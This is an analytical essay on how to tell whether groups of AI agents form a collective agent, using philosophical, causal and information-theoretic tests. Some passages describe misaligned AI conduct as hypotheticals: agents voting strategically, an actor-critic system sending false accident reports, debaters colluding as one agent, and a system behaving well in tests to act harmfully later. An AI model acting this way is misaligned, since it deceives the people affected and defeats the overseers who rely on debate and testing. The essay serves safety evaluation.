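Members can also vote strategically. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach. If she expects to be outvoted on the breach, she can also vote that there was no contract, and the court then finds the defendant not liable, as she thinks it should. The court's record is consistent, but an analyst who reads it as the court's honest belief about contracts will predict the next contract case badly. Judge 1's goals would be a better basis for prediction. An AI agent with a stake in the outcome could exploit a checklist in the same way.

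### Real goals and as-if goals

Some philosophers deny that any procedure could give a group real intentions. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Manuel Velasquez argues that an organisation's members always cause its actions, and that corporations have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. As Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Velasquez holds that a person has intrinsic intentions because they literally exist in her conscious mind. On his view, someone who attributes an intention to a company is either drawing an analogy with a person or declaring that others should treat the company as if it had one, as the law often does.

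Pettit discusses an older and simpler version of this objection by Anthony Quinton, who held that a group's attitudes are just those of all or most of its members. The example of the worker-owned company is a good answer to Quinton, because the company adopts a plan that none of its workers supports. It is a weaker answer to Velasquez, who can agree that the procedure produced the decision and still deny that the company intends anything.

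List replies that economists model firms as rational agents, and that scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union the same way during the Cold War. If we can't explain some groups' behaviour without ascribing goals to them, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think the goals are real, just as we believe in gravity because our best physical theories require it. The reason is provisional because our best theories could change.

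List's argument requires that a group's goals be indispensable for explaining its behaviour, which is much harder to show than that they are convenient. An economist may treat a firm as a profit-seeker only because she has no time to study its managers. The argument is stronger when a group keeps pursuing the same goal while its members and procedures change. Suppose a company replaces its directors, reorganises twice and still finds a way round each new regulation that threatens its main market. The goal of protecting that market explains the whole pattern, whereas an explanation based on particular managers would have to be replaced after every reorganisation.

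An analyst can plan for such a goal without settling whether it is intrinsic, because the company will look for the next loophole either way. The distinction may matter more for deciding who is to blame. If the AI agents in a team aren't conscious, then on Velasquez's view each of them, like the team, has only as-if intentions, so his objection gives no reason to treat the members as agents but not the team.

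### Group agents as a kind of AI

List thinks that group agents and AI systems have much in common, since both can pursue goals and neither is an individual human. He suggests regarding group agents as AI systems that run on social "hardware", with a company's rules and meetings doing the job that circuits do in a robot and cells do in an animal. Group agents and AI systems also both have to combine inputs from several sources and revise their beliefs as new information arrives.

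List draws on a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an agent if treating it as one yields plenty of useful predictions. Dennett thinks passing the test is what being an agent amounts to, whereas List takes it as good but fallible evidence that the thing meets the conditions for agency.

List also notes that a company's attitudes depend on those of the people who make it up, whereas the designers of an AI system only cause it to be the way it is, as parents do with a child. A team of AI agents is like a company in this respect, even though all of its hardware is electronic, because the agents make up the team. The results about combining judgements therefore apply to it. List observed in 2021 that research on multi-agent systems tended to focus on how agents interact, and less on whether the whole system becomes an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*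 (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) has since approached that question through behaviour alone.

### A team with a shared plan file

Suppose three AI agents are moving an online shop to a new database. They share a plan file that gives the goal (lose no orders), lists the tables they have copied and assigns the next jobs. On List and Pettit's account, the file could hold the team's beliefs and goals, as minutes can for a company. It does so only if the agents keep it accurate and act on it. If agent A discovers that a table marked "copied" is missing a thousand orders, it should correct the entry, and agent B should then keep the old table instead of deleting it. If someone changes the goal to "finish by Friday", the agents should change which risks they take. A team whose agents update the file but work from their own instructions would not meet this condition.

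The team also needs a way to handle contradictions. Agent A might write that the shop will close during the move, and agent B might write a day later that it will stay open. If the agents notice and settle the conflict themselves, the team has some of the consistency that Pettit requires, but if a human manager settles every conflict, the consistency comes from her. Pettit considers the objection that an agent's behaviour must come from its own internal organisation, not remote control, and answers that the groups he has in mind form their own judgements. That answer applies to a team whose manager settles every conflict only if she counts as a member.

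Bratman's conditions require more than a shared file. Each agent would have to intend that the team complete the whole move, and be ready to change its own plan to fit the others'. The coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment shared a folder but tended to keep to their own modules, which suggests that many of them had no such intention. Common knowledge is also hard to get, since agent A may know that agent B can open the file without knowing whether B has read the latest version.

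Writing "we are moving the shop" in every message is weak evidence that an agent has Searle's "we" attitude, because a language model may simply be copying "we" from its instructions.

### Copies that never communicate

Suppose a thousand copies of one model each advise a different customer, with no communication or shared memory, and all recommend the same kettle. In Quinton's sense, the group wants to sell that kettle, because every member does. If one copy learns that the kettle can catch fire, that copy stops recommending it, but the other 999 continue. The group has no belief of its own to update, so it doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions.

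If the developer retrains the model every night on all the conversations, the warning may reach every copy by morning. The copies and the training process together can then learn from experience in a way that the copies alone can't, so the combined system is a better candidate for a single agent.

Copies like these would usually fail Bratman's conditions too, but a lack of communication doesn't guarantee this. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd may both return to the entrance, each expecting the other to think of it. Copies of one model could be unusually good at this, because each can predict the others from what it would do in their place. If each copy intended a joint result and relied on the others to reason the same way, the copies might come close to sharing an intention without communicating. A single copy could even have Searle's "we" attitude while being wrong about what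 the others were doing. Blocking the channels between agents makes coordination harder but doesn't rule it out.

### What an analyst can check

An analyst can test some of these conditions by watching a group and changing its circumstances, but others depend on what the members believe and intend.

| Condition | Evidence from outside | What requires access to members |
|---|---|---|
| The group represents the world | Its actions change when the facts do, whichever member learns of them first | Which records the members rely on |
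| The group has a goal | It finds another route when someone blocks the first | Whether members pursue the group's goal or their own |
| The group stays consistent | Its decisions fit together over time | Whether members vote sincerely |
| Intentions interlock | Members help each other and adjust their plans | What each member intends, and why |
| Members have common knowledge | Logs show which messages each member received | What each believes about the others |
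| Members have a "we" attitude | Very little, since private aims can produce the same behaviour | Whether each sees its action as part of a joint one |
| Intentions are intrinsic | Nothing decisive | Whether members are conscious, which access may not settle |

The outside tests are most informative when the analyst can intervene. A company can plant a false entry in its own team's plan file and see which agents act on it, while someone studying agents on the open web may have to wait for circumstances to change on their own.

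Group members are easier to examine in some ways when they are AI agents than when they are people. An analyst may be able to read an agent's instructions, memory and written reasoning, and rerun a task with one message changed. But the written reasoning can omit what influenced the agent's choice, so a transcript with no mention of a joint plan doesn't prove that there wasn't one.

The most useful conditions for predicting what a group will do next are that it responds to facts, pursues a goal and stays consistent. A group can meet all three even if few of its members have a "we" attitude. For example, a company can defend the same market for decades while most of its staff think mainly about their own jobs.

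## A causal test of collective agency

An analyst can look for a group's goal by changing the group's circumstances and checking whether it responds as one rational agent would. Suppose two pricing agents sell the same kettle in an online marketplace, and both charge £10. Perhaps each kettle costs its seller about £10, including the marketplace's fee, and competition has pushed the price down to cost. Or perhaps it costs £4, nobody will pay more than £10, and the agents are charging what a single owner of both shops would charge. The price alone can't distinguish these cases, but cutting the marketplace's fee by £2 a kettle could. Competing sellers would undercut each other until the price fell to about £8, whereas a single owner would keep it at £10.

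Jørgensen and colleagues use comparisons of this kind to define collective agency. They count a group as a collective agent when a simpler model, which replaces the group with one rational agent, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to some part of the system, such as the fee cut. The members don't need to share intentions, and the analyst doesn't need to find records that function as the group's beliefs, which List and Pettit's account requires. The definition extends earlier work on when a single thing counts as an agent.

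### Predicting agents and devices

Dennett's test for agency, which List also uses, involves choosing between two ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent and predicting its behaviour from its beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is physically described by a vast list of numbers, but you can predict much of its play by assuming it wants to win. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

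In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss these examples and calculate how probable each description is. They observe a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an agent heading for one of the balloons, or a device that follows a table of reactions, such as "when facing a wall, turn right". Let *G* be the probability that such an agent would have made the observed moves, and *D* the probability that a device would have made them. If the two descriptions are equally likely before the moves are observed, the probability afterwards that the triangle is an agent is *G* / (*G* + *D*).

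When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 900 to one. They still did so when the triangle took 66 steps to get to a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed for changes of mind would call it an agent, while one who assumed a fixed goal would call it a device.

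Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this calculation considers only what a thing actually does. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water as well as any agent could, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. They therefore define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It can try to go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. If a researcher changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, trying to go left becomes the better choice, with probability 0.7. A mouse that learns to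 do so is an agent under this definition.

The researcher has to keep the new ice in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. Kenton and colleagues represent lasting changes like this with mechanism variables, which stand for the rules behind events. Where the mouse goes on one trial is an event, while its habit of going right and the slipperiness of the ice are mechanisms. The researcher can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake by changing the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse will then stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

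Whether a system counts as an agent under this test depends on how much of its history the researcher includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep operating as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most AI systems that learn from rewards the same way, once training has finished and the system's rule of behaviour is fixed. AlphaGo's trained network wouldn't adapt to a change in the rules of Go, so it fails their test on its own, although it is an excellent candidate for Dennett's intentional stance.

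### Degrees of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score, based on how much better you can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by tossing a coin. Suppose a mouse knows where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives a probability of 0.8 to moves towards the cheese and 0.2 to moves away. The score is the average gain in the natural logarithm of the predicted probability:

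0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away gets the same score, because the position of the cheese predicts the mouse's behaviour equally well. The score is zero for any goal that the mouse can't affect.

A low score can also mean that an agent lacks the ability to reach its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes. It chose the best move less often in larger and more obstructed mazes, although its instructions were the same. When the researchers left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who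 saw only those moves might conclude that its goal was to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues mention a partial remedy by Everitt and colleagues (2025), who take an agent's abilities into account when measuring how far it pursues a goal. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations and found a rough map of the maze, including the goal's location. A group of agents has no single set of internal representations to examine, so evidence from its behaviour matters more.

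Kenton and colleagues' method can find several agents in one system, but it sometimes merges agents it should keep apart. They consider a person and a robot that share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, which only the person knows. Because the method separates agents by their goals, it assigns all the decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and leave correcting it to future work.

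### Putting one agent in place of several

Jørgensen and colleagues start with a detailed model of the group to determine when merging agents is correct. The model, called a causal game, is a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Each item also has a mechanism variable behind it. The analyst also needs an assumption about how the agents reason. The main assumption is best response, which means each agent follows whatever rule gives it the highest expected payoff, given how the other agents and the rest of the game behave. The game is in equilibrium when every agent does this at once, and a game can have several equilibria.

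The analyst then builds a simple model with one agent in the group's place, and connects the two models with two translations. The first, τ, turns outcomes for the members into an outcome for the group, such as two shops' prices into one price. The second, ω, turns interventions on the members into interventions on the single agent, such as a lower fee for each seller into a lower fee for one owner. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention *y* that ω can translate,

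P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P′(*V*′ after ω(*y*))

Here *V* is everything that happens in the detailed model, *V*′ is everything that happens in the simple one, and P and P′ are the probabilities in each. Intervening on the members and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as applying the translated intervention to the single agent. The equation must also hold when nobody intervenes. If the detailed model has several equilibria, the simple model must reproduce all of them and add no others.

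For the kettle sellers, competition leads to a price of £8 after the fee cut, while the one-owner model predicts £10. The equation fails, so the sellers aren't a collective agent that maximises their joint profit. If the price had stayed at £10, the one-owner model would have correctly predicted the result of one intervention out of the many the analyst could try.

### Goals that fit anything

Without a further condition, this definition would count anything as an agent, including a brick or any group of people, because any behaviour is a best response to a goal that gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues note that assigning such a constant goal never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no real predictions.

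An additional non-triviality condition requires an agent to follow different rules in at least two contexts. A context is a setting of all the other mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually lies. A brick follows the same rule in every context, so it is at most a trivial agent.

This condition doesn't require the goal to explain why the rule changed, so things that aren't agents can meet it. A wooden door swells in a damp climate, so the same push opens it less far than in a dry one. Its rule depends on the context, and a constant goal still fits everything it does, so it satisfies the definition of a non-trivial agent. Kenton and colleagues' method excludes the door, because they also check whether a response stops once it has no effect on anything. The mouse stops adapting when its moves no longer affect anything, but the door swells even if nobody will ever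 use it. An analyst could add this check to Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, or accept only goals that rule out some of the things the group might have done.

### A goal that neither part has

Jørgensen and colleagues' clearest example of a collective agent is an actor-critic system from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The critic predicts the reward for each action and is scored only on its accuracy. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the action it chooses, so neither part is maximising the actual reward.

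In an invented example, the system picks a route for a van and earns a reward when the van arrives on time. The van is on time with probability 0.8 if the road is clear and 0.3 if it is jammed. The motorway is clear with probability 0.9 and the back road with probability 0.6. The critic predicts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 for the motorway and 0.60 for the back road, so the actor picks the motorway. Roadworks then cut the motorway's chance of being clear to 0.2. The critic's prediction for the motorway drops to 0.40, and the actor switches to the back road.

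A single agent that wanted on-time deliveries would have made the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a one-agent model is a valid abstraction of a system like this one, which has two actions and two possible states of the world. The abstraction remains valid however an intervention changes the effects of the actions or the rewards for each state.

The pair's goal matters for safety. If the system could also send false accident reports that scared other drivers off the motorway, the critic would predict a high reward for doing so, and the actor would send them. Yet when a standard method for analysing single agents is applied to the detailed model, it suggests that neither part has any incentive to influence the state of the world, here the traffic. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that a one-agent diagram would reveal this kind of incentive, and Jørgensen and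 colleagues justify using one.

Even here, the one-agent model can fail while the critic is still learning, because it assumes a perfectly accurate critic. It also leaves the critic out, so an analyst can't use it to predict the effects of tampering with the critic. If an attacker froze the critic's predictions just before the roadworks, the actor would keep choosing the motorway and the van would often be late. To predict the effects of that kind of attack, the analyst needs the two-part model.

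### Two agents with the same goal

Agents with identical goals do not necessarily form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and always receive the same payoff. The 0 and 1 could represent an old and a new file format for records that the agents share.

| | Agent B chooses 0 | Agent B chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
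| Agent A chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

If agent B uses the old format, agent A's best response is to use it too, because switching alone would cut the payoff from 1 to 0. Agent B is in the same position. Both can therefore keep using the old format indefinitely, although both would prefer to use the new one together. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. The detailed model has two equilibria and the simple model has one, so the equation fails. Two agents that share a goal and best-respond to each other are therefore not necessarily a collective agent, even if they happen to settle on the new format.

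The result changes if the agents use what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, where each agent chooses as if the other will respond to its choice. Agent A works out that agent B would match its choice, giving a payoff of 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1, so it chooses 1. Agent B reasons in the same way, and together they do what a single agent would have done.

For this to work, each agent has to know that the other is an agent and what it wants. First-mover rationality can also backfire. If a fault leaves agent B stuck on the old format and agent A doesn't know, A will still choose the new one and both will get nothing, whereas a best responder would have got 1. To tell whether two AI agents will act as one, an analyst therefore needs to study how they reason about each other as well as the goals in their instructions. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that this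 may matter especially for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves or can read each other's parameters.

### Countries as agents

Real groups rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also used a simulation to measure how close the match was. It had 1,000 citizens, divided among five countries, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. A citizen's payoff is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's pollution and *Q* is the world's. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but are harmed by the world total. The values of *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person.

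The researchers intervened by lowering *a* for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a payoff of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences, and tested it on 500 others. Their baseline always predicted that pollution would not change. They tried three ways of voting.

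| Voting method | How each country decides | Error of baseline | Error of one-agent model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty their best policy, and the country picks the level with the highest total payoff | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The country adopts the middle level among those its citizens vote for | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
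| Random dictator | One citizen, picked at random, decides for the country | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was certain to be good because, when citizens report honestly, their payoffs add up to a payoff of exactly the form the researchers assumed for a country. The one-agent model is therefore exact, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more informative because a median vote was not guaranteed to look like one agent's choice.

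The random dictator fails the test even though, once chance has picked the dictators, every country acts exactly like one rational agent, because one rational citizen is deciding. The next draw may pick someone with different preferences, so an analyst who doesn't know who will decide can't find one set of preferences that predicts what the country will do from one draw to the next.

Even the median result gives only limited support to the idea that the countries are agents, because the translation is very flexible. In the one-agent model, a country chooses *q* = α/2 − δ*Q*, where α measures how much it values its own pollution and δ how much it minds the world's. Whatever pollution levels the votes produce, each country has some value of α that makes its level rational. The low error therefore shows mainly that the network could predict α from the citizens' preferences. A harder test would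 be to change only the other countries' preferences, which should leave the country's α unchanged, and check whether the country responds as the formula predicts. The researchers made interventions like this, but used them to estimate δ.

### Ruling out a collective agent

For safety, it would be valuable to prove that a group can't be a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues have a first result of this kind, which they call Proposition 16. It starts from a simple model that is a valid abstraction and in which every setting of the mechanisms corresponds to some possible intervention on the detailed model. The group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model if two conditions hold:

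- Every member follows a fixed rule, which stays the same however the other mechanisms change.
- The translation of what the group observes loses no information.

Each context for the group corresponds to an intervention on the detailed model. The members' rules are the same after every such intervention, so the members always respond to the same observations in the same way. Since the translation preserves every difference between observations, the same is true of the group as a whole. The group's rule is therefore the same in every context, so the group fails the non-triviality condition.

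An example shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose a building has ten heaters with fixed rules, and each runs longer the colder it gets. The simple model records only whether a day is "cold" or "warm". In a harsher winter, the "cold" days are colder, so the heaters run longer on them. In the model, the building seems to have changed its rule for cold days, although no heater's rule has changed.

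Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this to check AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI agents argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The method depends on the debaters being real opponents, because if they worked together as one agent with some other goal, the judge could not rely on each to expose the other's mistakes.

However, the proposition doesn't prove that a group is harmless. For example, ten copies of a language model whose training has finished follow a fixed rule in one sense, because the same input always gives the same output probabilities. If an analyst counts everything the copies read as an observation, the first condition holds, but they could still read about a new obstacle and plan a way around it, just as AlphaGo's trained network can respond to a move it has never seen. If she instead treats each month's instructions as part of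 the context, the copies' rules change from month to month and the proposition doesn't apply.

### How much depends on the analyst's choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices of this kind are unavoidable. They think that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first adopting a frame, which consists of four commitments. For the kettle sellers, an analyst would have to decide:

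- where the boundary lies, for example whether the marketplace's own software is part of the group
- which causes to include when working out whether the group is the source of its own actions
- which goals count as meaningful
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

Each choice can change whether a system counts as an agent. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can look like an agent whose goal is 20 degrees, unless the analyst has a principle for ruling out that goal. Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and don't yet define a frame mathematically.

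Collective agency depends on the frame, but it can still be tested once the frame is fixed. Someone walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, but everyone who uses the same frame measures the same speed. Similarly, two analysts who agree on the boundary, the translations and the interventions can check whether the one-agent model predicts correctly. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice of frame. A safety analyst can reasonably start from the changes that she might make or that are likely to happen anyway.

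Suppose each kettle seller keeps its price at £10 only because it expects the other to retaliate against any cut. The one-owner model correctly predicts that a lower fee won't reduce the price. But if one seller is going to leave the marketplace on Friday, retaliation no longer deters it, and it may undercut the other on Thursday, which a single owner would have no reason to do. An official who sets fees can treat the sellers as one agent, but one who decides how sellers join and leave needs to model them separately.

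Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical about measuring goals. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Likewise, the kettle sellers' behaviour might fit the goal of earning the highest joint profit or of avoiding a price war. An analyst can distinguish two such goals with an intervention that should produce a different response under each, but there will always be finer distinctions she hasn't tested.

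Their other main concern is specific to groups. When two mice compete for cheese and one moves away from it, the other can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To decide, it has to model a mouse that may be modelling it in turn. Calculating what both will do takes exponentially more work as the number of possible decisions grows. One of the main attractions of a valid one-agent model is that it lets the analyst avoid this calculation. But she first has to establish that the model is valid, by either calculating or observing what the real members do.

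### Interventions on real groups

Observing what the members do after an intervention can be expensive or dangerous. A marketplace can cut a fee for a week and reverse the cut if it causes trouble, but a hospital can't withhold patients' records to find out whether its agents have a common goal. The equation must also hold for every intervention that ω can translate, and an analyst will have time to test only a few. A group can therefore pass all her tests and still violate the equation under an important intervention she didn't try.

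She could intervene on copies of the agents in a simulation, where mistakes do little harm. Rajcic and Søgaard also favour simulations, but for observing behaviour without attributing goals, and they concede that people may later use the agents in ways the simulation didn't include. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals might behave well in a test because doing so helps it later. Changes that happen anyway, such as a supplier's price rise, avoid some of these problems, but other things often change at the same time.

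The evidence so far is also limited to small, artificial cases. The actor-critic system makes a single decision, the shared-payoff game has four outcomes, and the researchers chose the citizens' payoffs. None of the examples involves agents built on language models. The analysis describes only groups that have reached an equilibrium, so it doesn't cover agents that are still learning or whose behaviour keeps cycling. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest relaxing the rationality assumption to allow for agents that are only roughly rational. They think how accurate a one-agent model must be to count as approximately valid depends on the application.

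Researchers could run a fairly simple first test on language-model agents by cutting the cost of each treatment in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment from $4,000 to $3,000. It would then be possible to meet both the detection target and the budget, at an average of $810 a patient. A single capable agent that wanted to meet both requirements should then catch many more cases. If the team of agents still missed those cases because none of them ran the finished program, a one-agent model with that goal would have failed.

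## Tests based on information and joint capability

An analyst can't always change a group's circumstances, and often has only a log of what its members did. She can use the log to check whether the state of the whole group predicts the group's future better than the members' separate states do. She can also check whether the group completes tasks that no member could do alone.

### Information that only the whole carries

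Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For two quantities *X* and *Y*,

I(*X*; *Y*) = the sum, over all pairs of values, of p(*x*, *y*) × log₂ [p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) × p(*y*))]

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose two agents each display 0 or 1 at random, but their digits always match. "Both 0" and "both 1" each occur half the time instead of a quarter, so the fraction is 2 and the mutual information is one bit. If the agents chose independently, the mutual information would be zero.

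Synergy is information that several sources provide together and none provides separately. For example, the online shop is safe only when exactly one of its two security fixes is live. If each fix is live half the time, independently of the other, you can't learn anything about whether the service is safe by checking one fix, but you can determine whether it is safe by checking both. Information is redundant when each source provides it separately, and unique when only one source provides it.

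Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, used these ideas to study how systems change over time. The analyst chooses a feature *V* of the whole group, such as its total output. She calculates how well the present value of *V* predicts the next one, then subtracts what each member's present state predicts about it:

Ψ = I(*V* now; *V* next) − [I(*X*₁ now; *V* next) + … + I(*X*ₙ now; *V* next)]

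Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, calls this score the practical criterion and applies it to groups of AI agents. Rosas and colleagues call what the score detects "causal emergence", but calculating it requires only predictions, not the interventions required by the causal test in the previous section.

Two small cases show how the score works. In one, two agents pick new binary digits at random at every step, but the digits always match if the previous pair matched and differ if the previous pair differed. Let *V* be whether the digits match (their parity). The current value of *V* predicts the next one perfectly, which is worth one bit. Neither agent's digit alone helps predict whether the next pair will match, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit. If the pattern held only 90 per cent of the time, the score would be about +0.53.

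In the other case, both agents always display the same digit and never change it. Let *V* be that digit. *V* predicts its own next value perfectly, but each agent's display also predicts it perfectly, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Ten such copies would score −9. Copies acting in lockstep therefore fail the test badly, even though they are as closely aligned as a group can be.

### Where the score misleads

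A negative score doesn't rule out synergy, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every member that has it. Suppose three agents each display two binary digits. The first digit is the same for all three and never changes. The second digits are random, except that their sum always stays odd or always stays even. If *V* consists of the common digit and whether the sum is odd, it carries two bits of information about its own future. The common digit gives each agent one of these bits, so the formula subtracts that bit three times and the score is 2 − 3 = −1, even though whether the sum is odd is one bit of synergy.

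*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back what the formula subtracted too often. The formula subtracted the common digit three times instead of once, so the correction adds two bits and the score becomes +1. The score for the ten copies in lockstep rises from −9 to 0, which is right because they have no synergy. Larger groups may need further corrections, since subgroups can share information too.

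An analyst could instead calculate every kind of redundant, unique and synergistic information in the group. But the number of kinds grows so fast with the number of sources that Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, consider this intractable for six or more. The analyst would also have to choose among rival definitions of redundancy, and the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that the verdict can depend on that choice. The corrected versions of the simple score also require this choice, though the simple score itself does not.

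A positive score can also mislead. Suppose two agents each pick a digit at random, keep it forever and never interact. Whether the digits match never changes, and neither digit alone predicts whether they match, so the score is again +1. This score comes entirely from the feature the analyst chose. She could find this out by checking whether each agent's digit predicts its own next digit, which it does here but not for the agents that keep picking new digits.

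Riedl and Rosas warn that when the members' terms are close to zero, a positive score "reflects the macro, not synergy", where the macro is the chosen feature. Taken strictly, this warning would also exclude a basic example of emergence used by Rosas and colleagues, the agents whose parity persists while their digits change. Riedl and Rosas allow exceptions to their rules if researchers give reasons. The score alone is therefore weak evidence about how a group works.

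### A guessing game with ten agents

In Riedl's experiments, ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, and they don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are.

Agents that all reason the same way can get stuck. Suppose the guesses of ten agents must add up to 128, and every agent keeps guessing the middle of the range that remains. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 13, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150 and 130. At that point 12 is too low, 13 is too high, and no whole number lies between them. The group could reach 128 if eight agents guessed 13 and two guessed 12, but this requires agents with the same feedback to behave differently.

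Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement it. One agent given this prompt reasoned that if someone else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

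For the practical criterion, *V* was the difference between the group's total and the target, and each member's state was the distance of its guess from an equal share of the target. Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents, which is the information about their next guesses that can be obtained only from both present guesses together.

Short records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each group's record with shuffled versions of it. Swapping guesses among the agents within a round keeps the total the same but removes lasting roles, such as always guessing low. Reordering short blocks of rounds keeps each guess with its agent but breaks up longer patterns over time. The table gives the main results, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

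| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion higher than in shuffled data | Yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | Yes (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's next error | No sign (p = 0.97) | No sign (p = 0.85) | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| A third agent adds to what the best pair predicts | Slightly (p = 0.026) | No sign | No sign |
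| Lasting differences between agents | Least common | More common | Most common |

The evidence from the practical criterion comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups individually had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. Someone with the log of a single group could not have used the criterion to tell whether that group had any synergy. The pairwise measure was significant in 32 per cent of all groups.

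The theory-of-mind groups look most like teams. Their agents took on the most distinct roles, and these were the only groups in which three agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error. Yet they showed the weakest evidence of synergy on both the practical criterion and the pairwise measure. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning themselves with the shared feedback, which made the group stable but its members' information largely redundant. Agents that coordinate more closely can therefore show less measured synergy, as copies acting in lockstep do.

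The prompts did not significantly change how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl concludes that a group's members need to share a goal and contribute different things. This is plausible for a game in which identical agents get stuck, but he tested no other task.

Some of the results also depend on how Riedl processed the data. His main analysis sorted guesses into two levels, high and low. When he used three levels and removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed pairwise synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). When he instead removed what simulated agents would do by guessing midpoints, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the comparison with simulated agents, with good reason, because it isolates synergy beyond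 what agents produce without coordinating. But another researcher who removed only the time trends could have reported the opposite ranking from the same logs.

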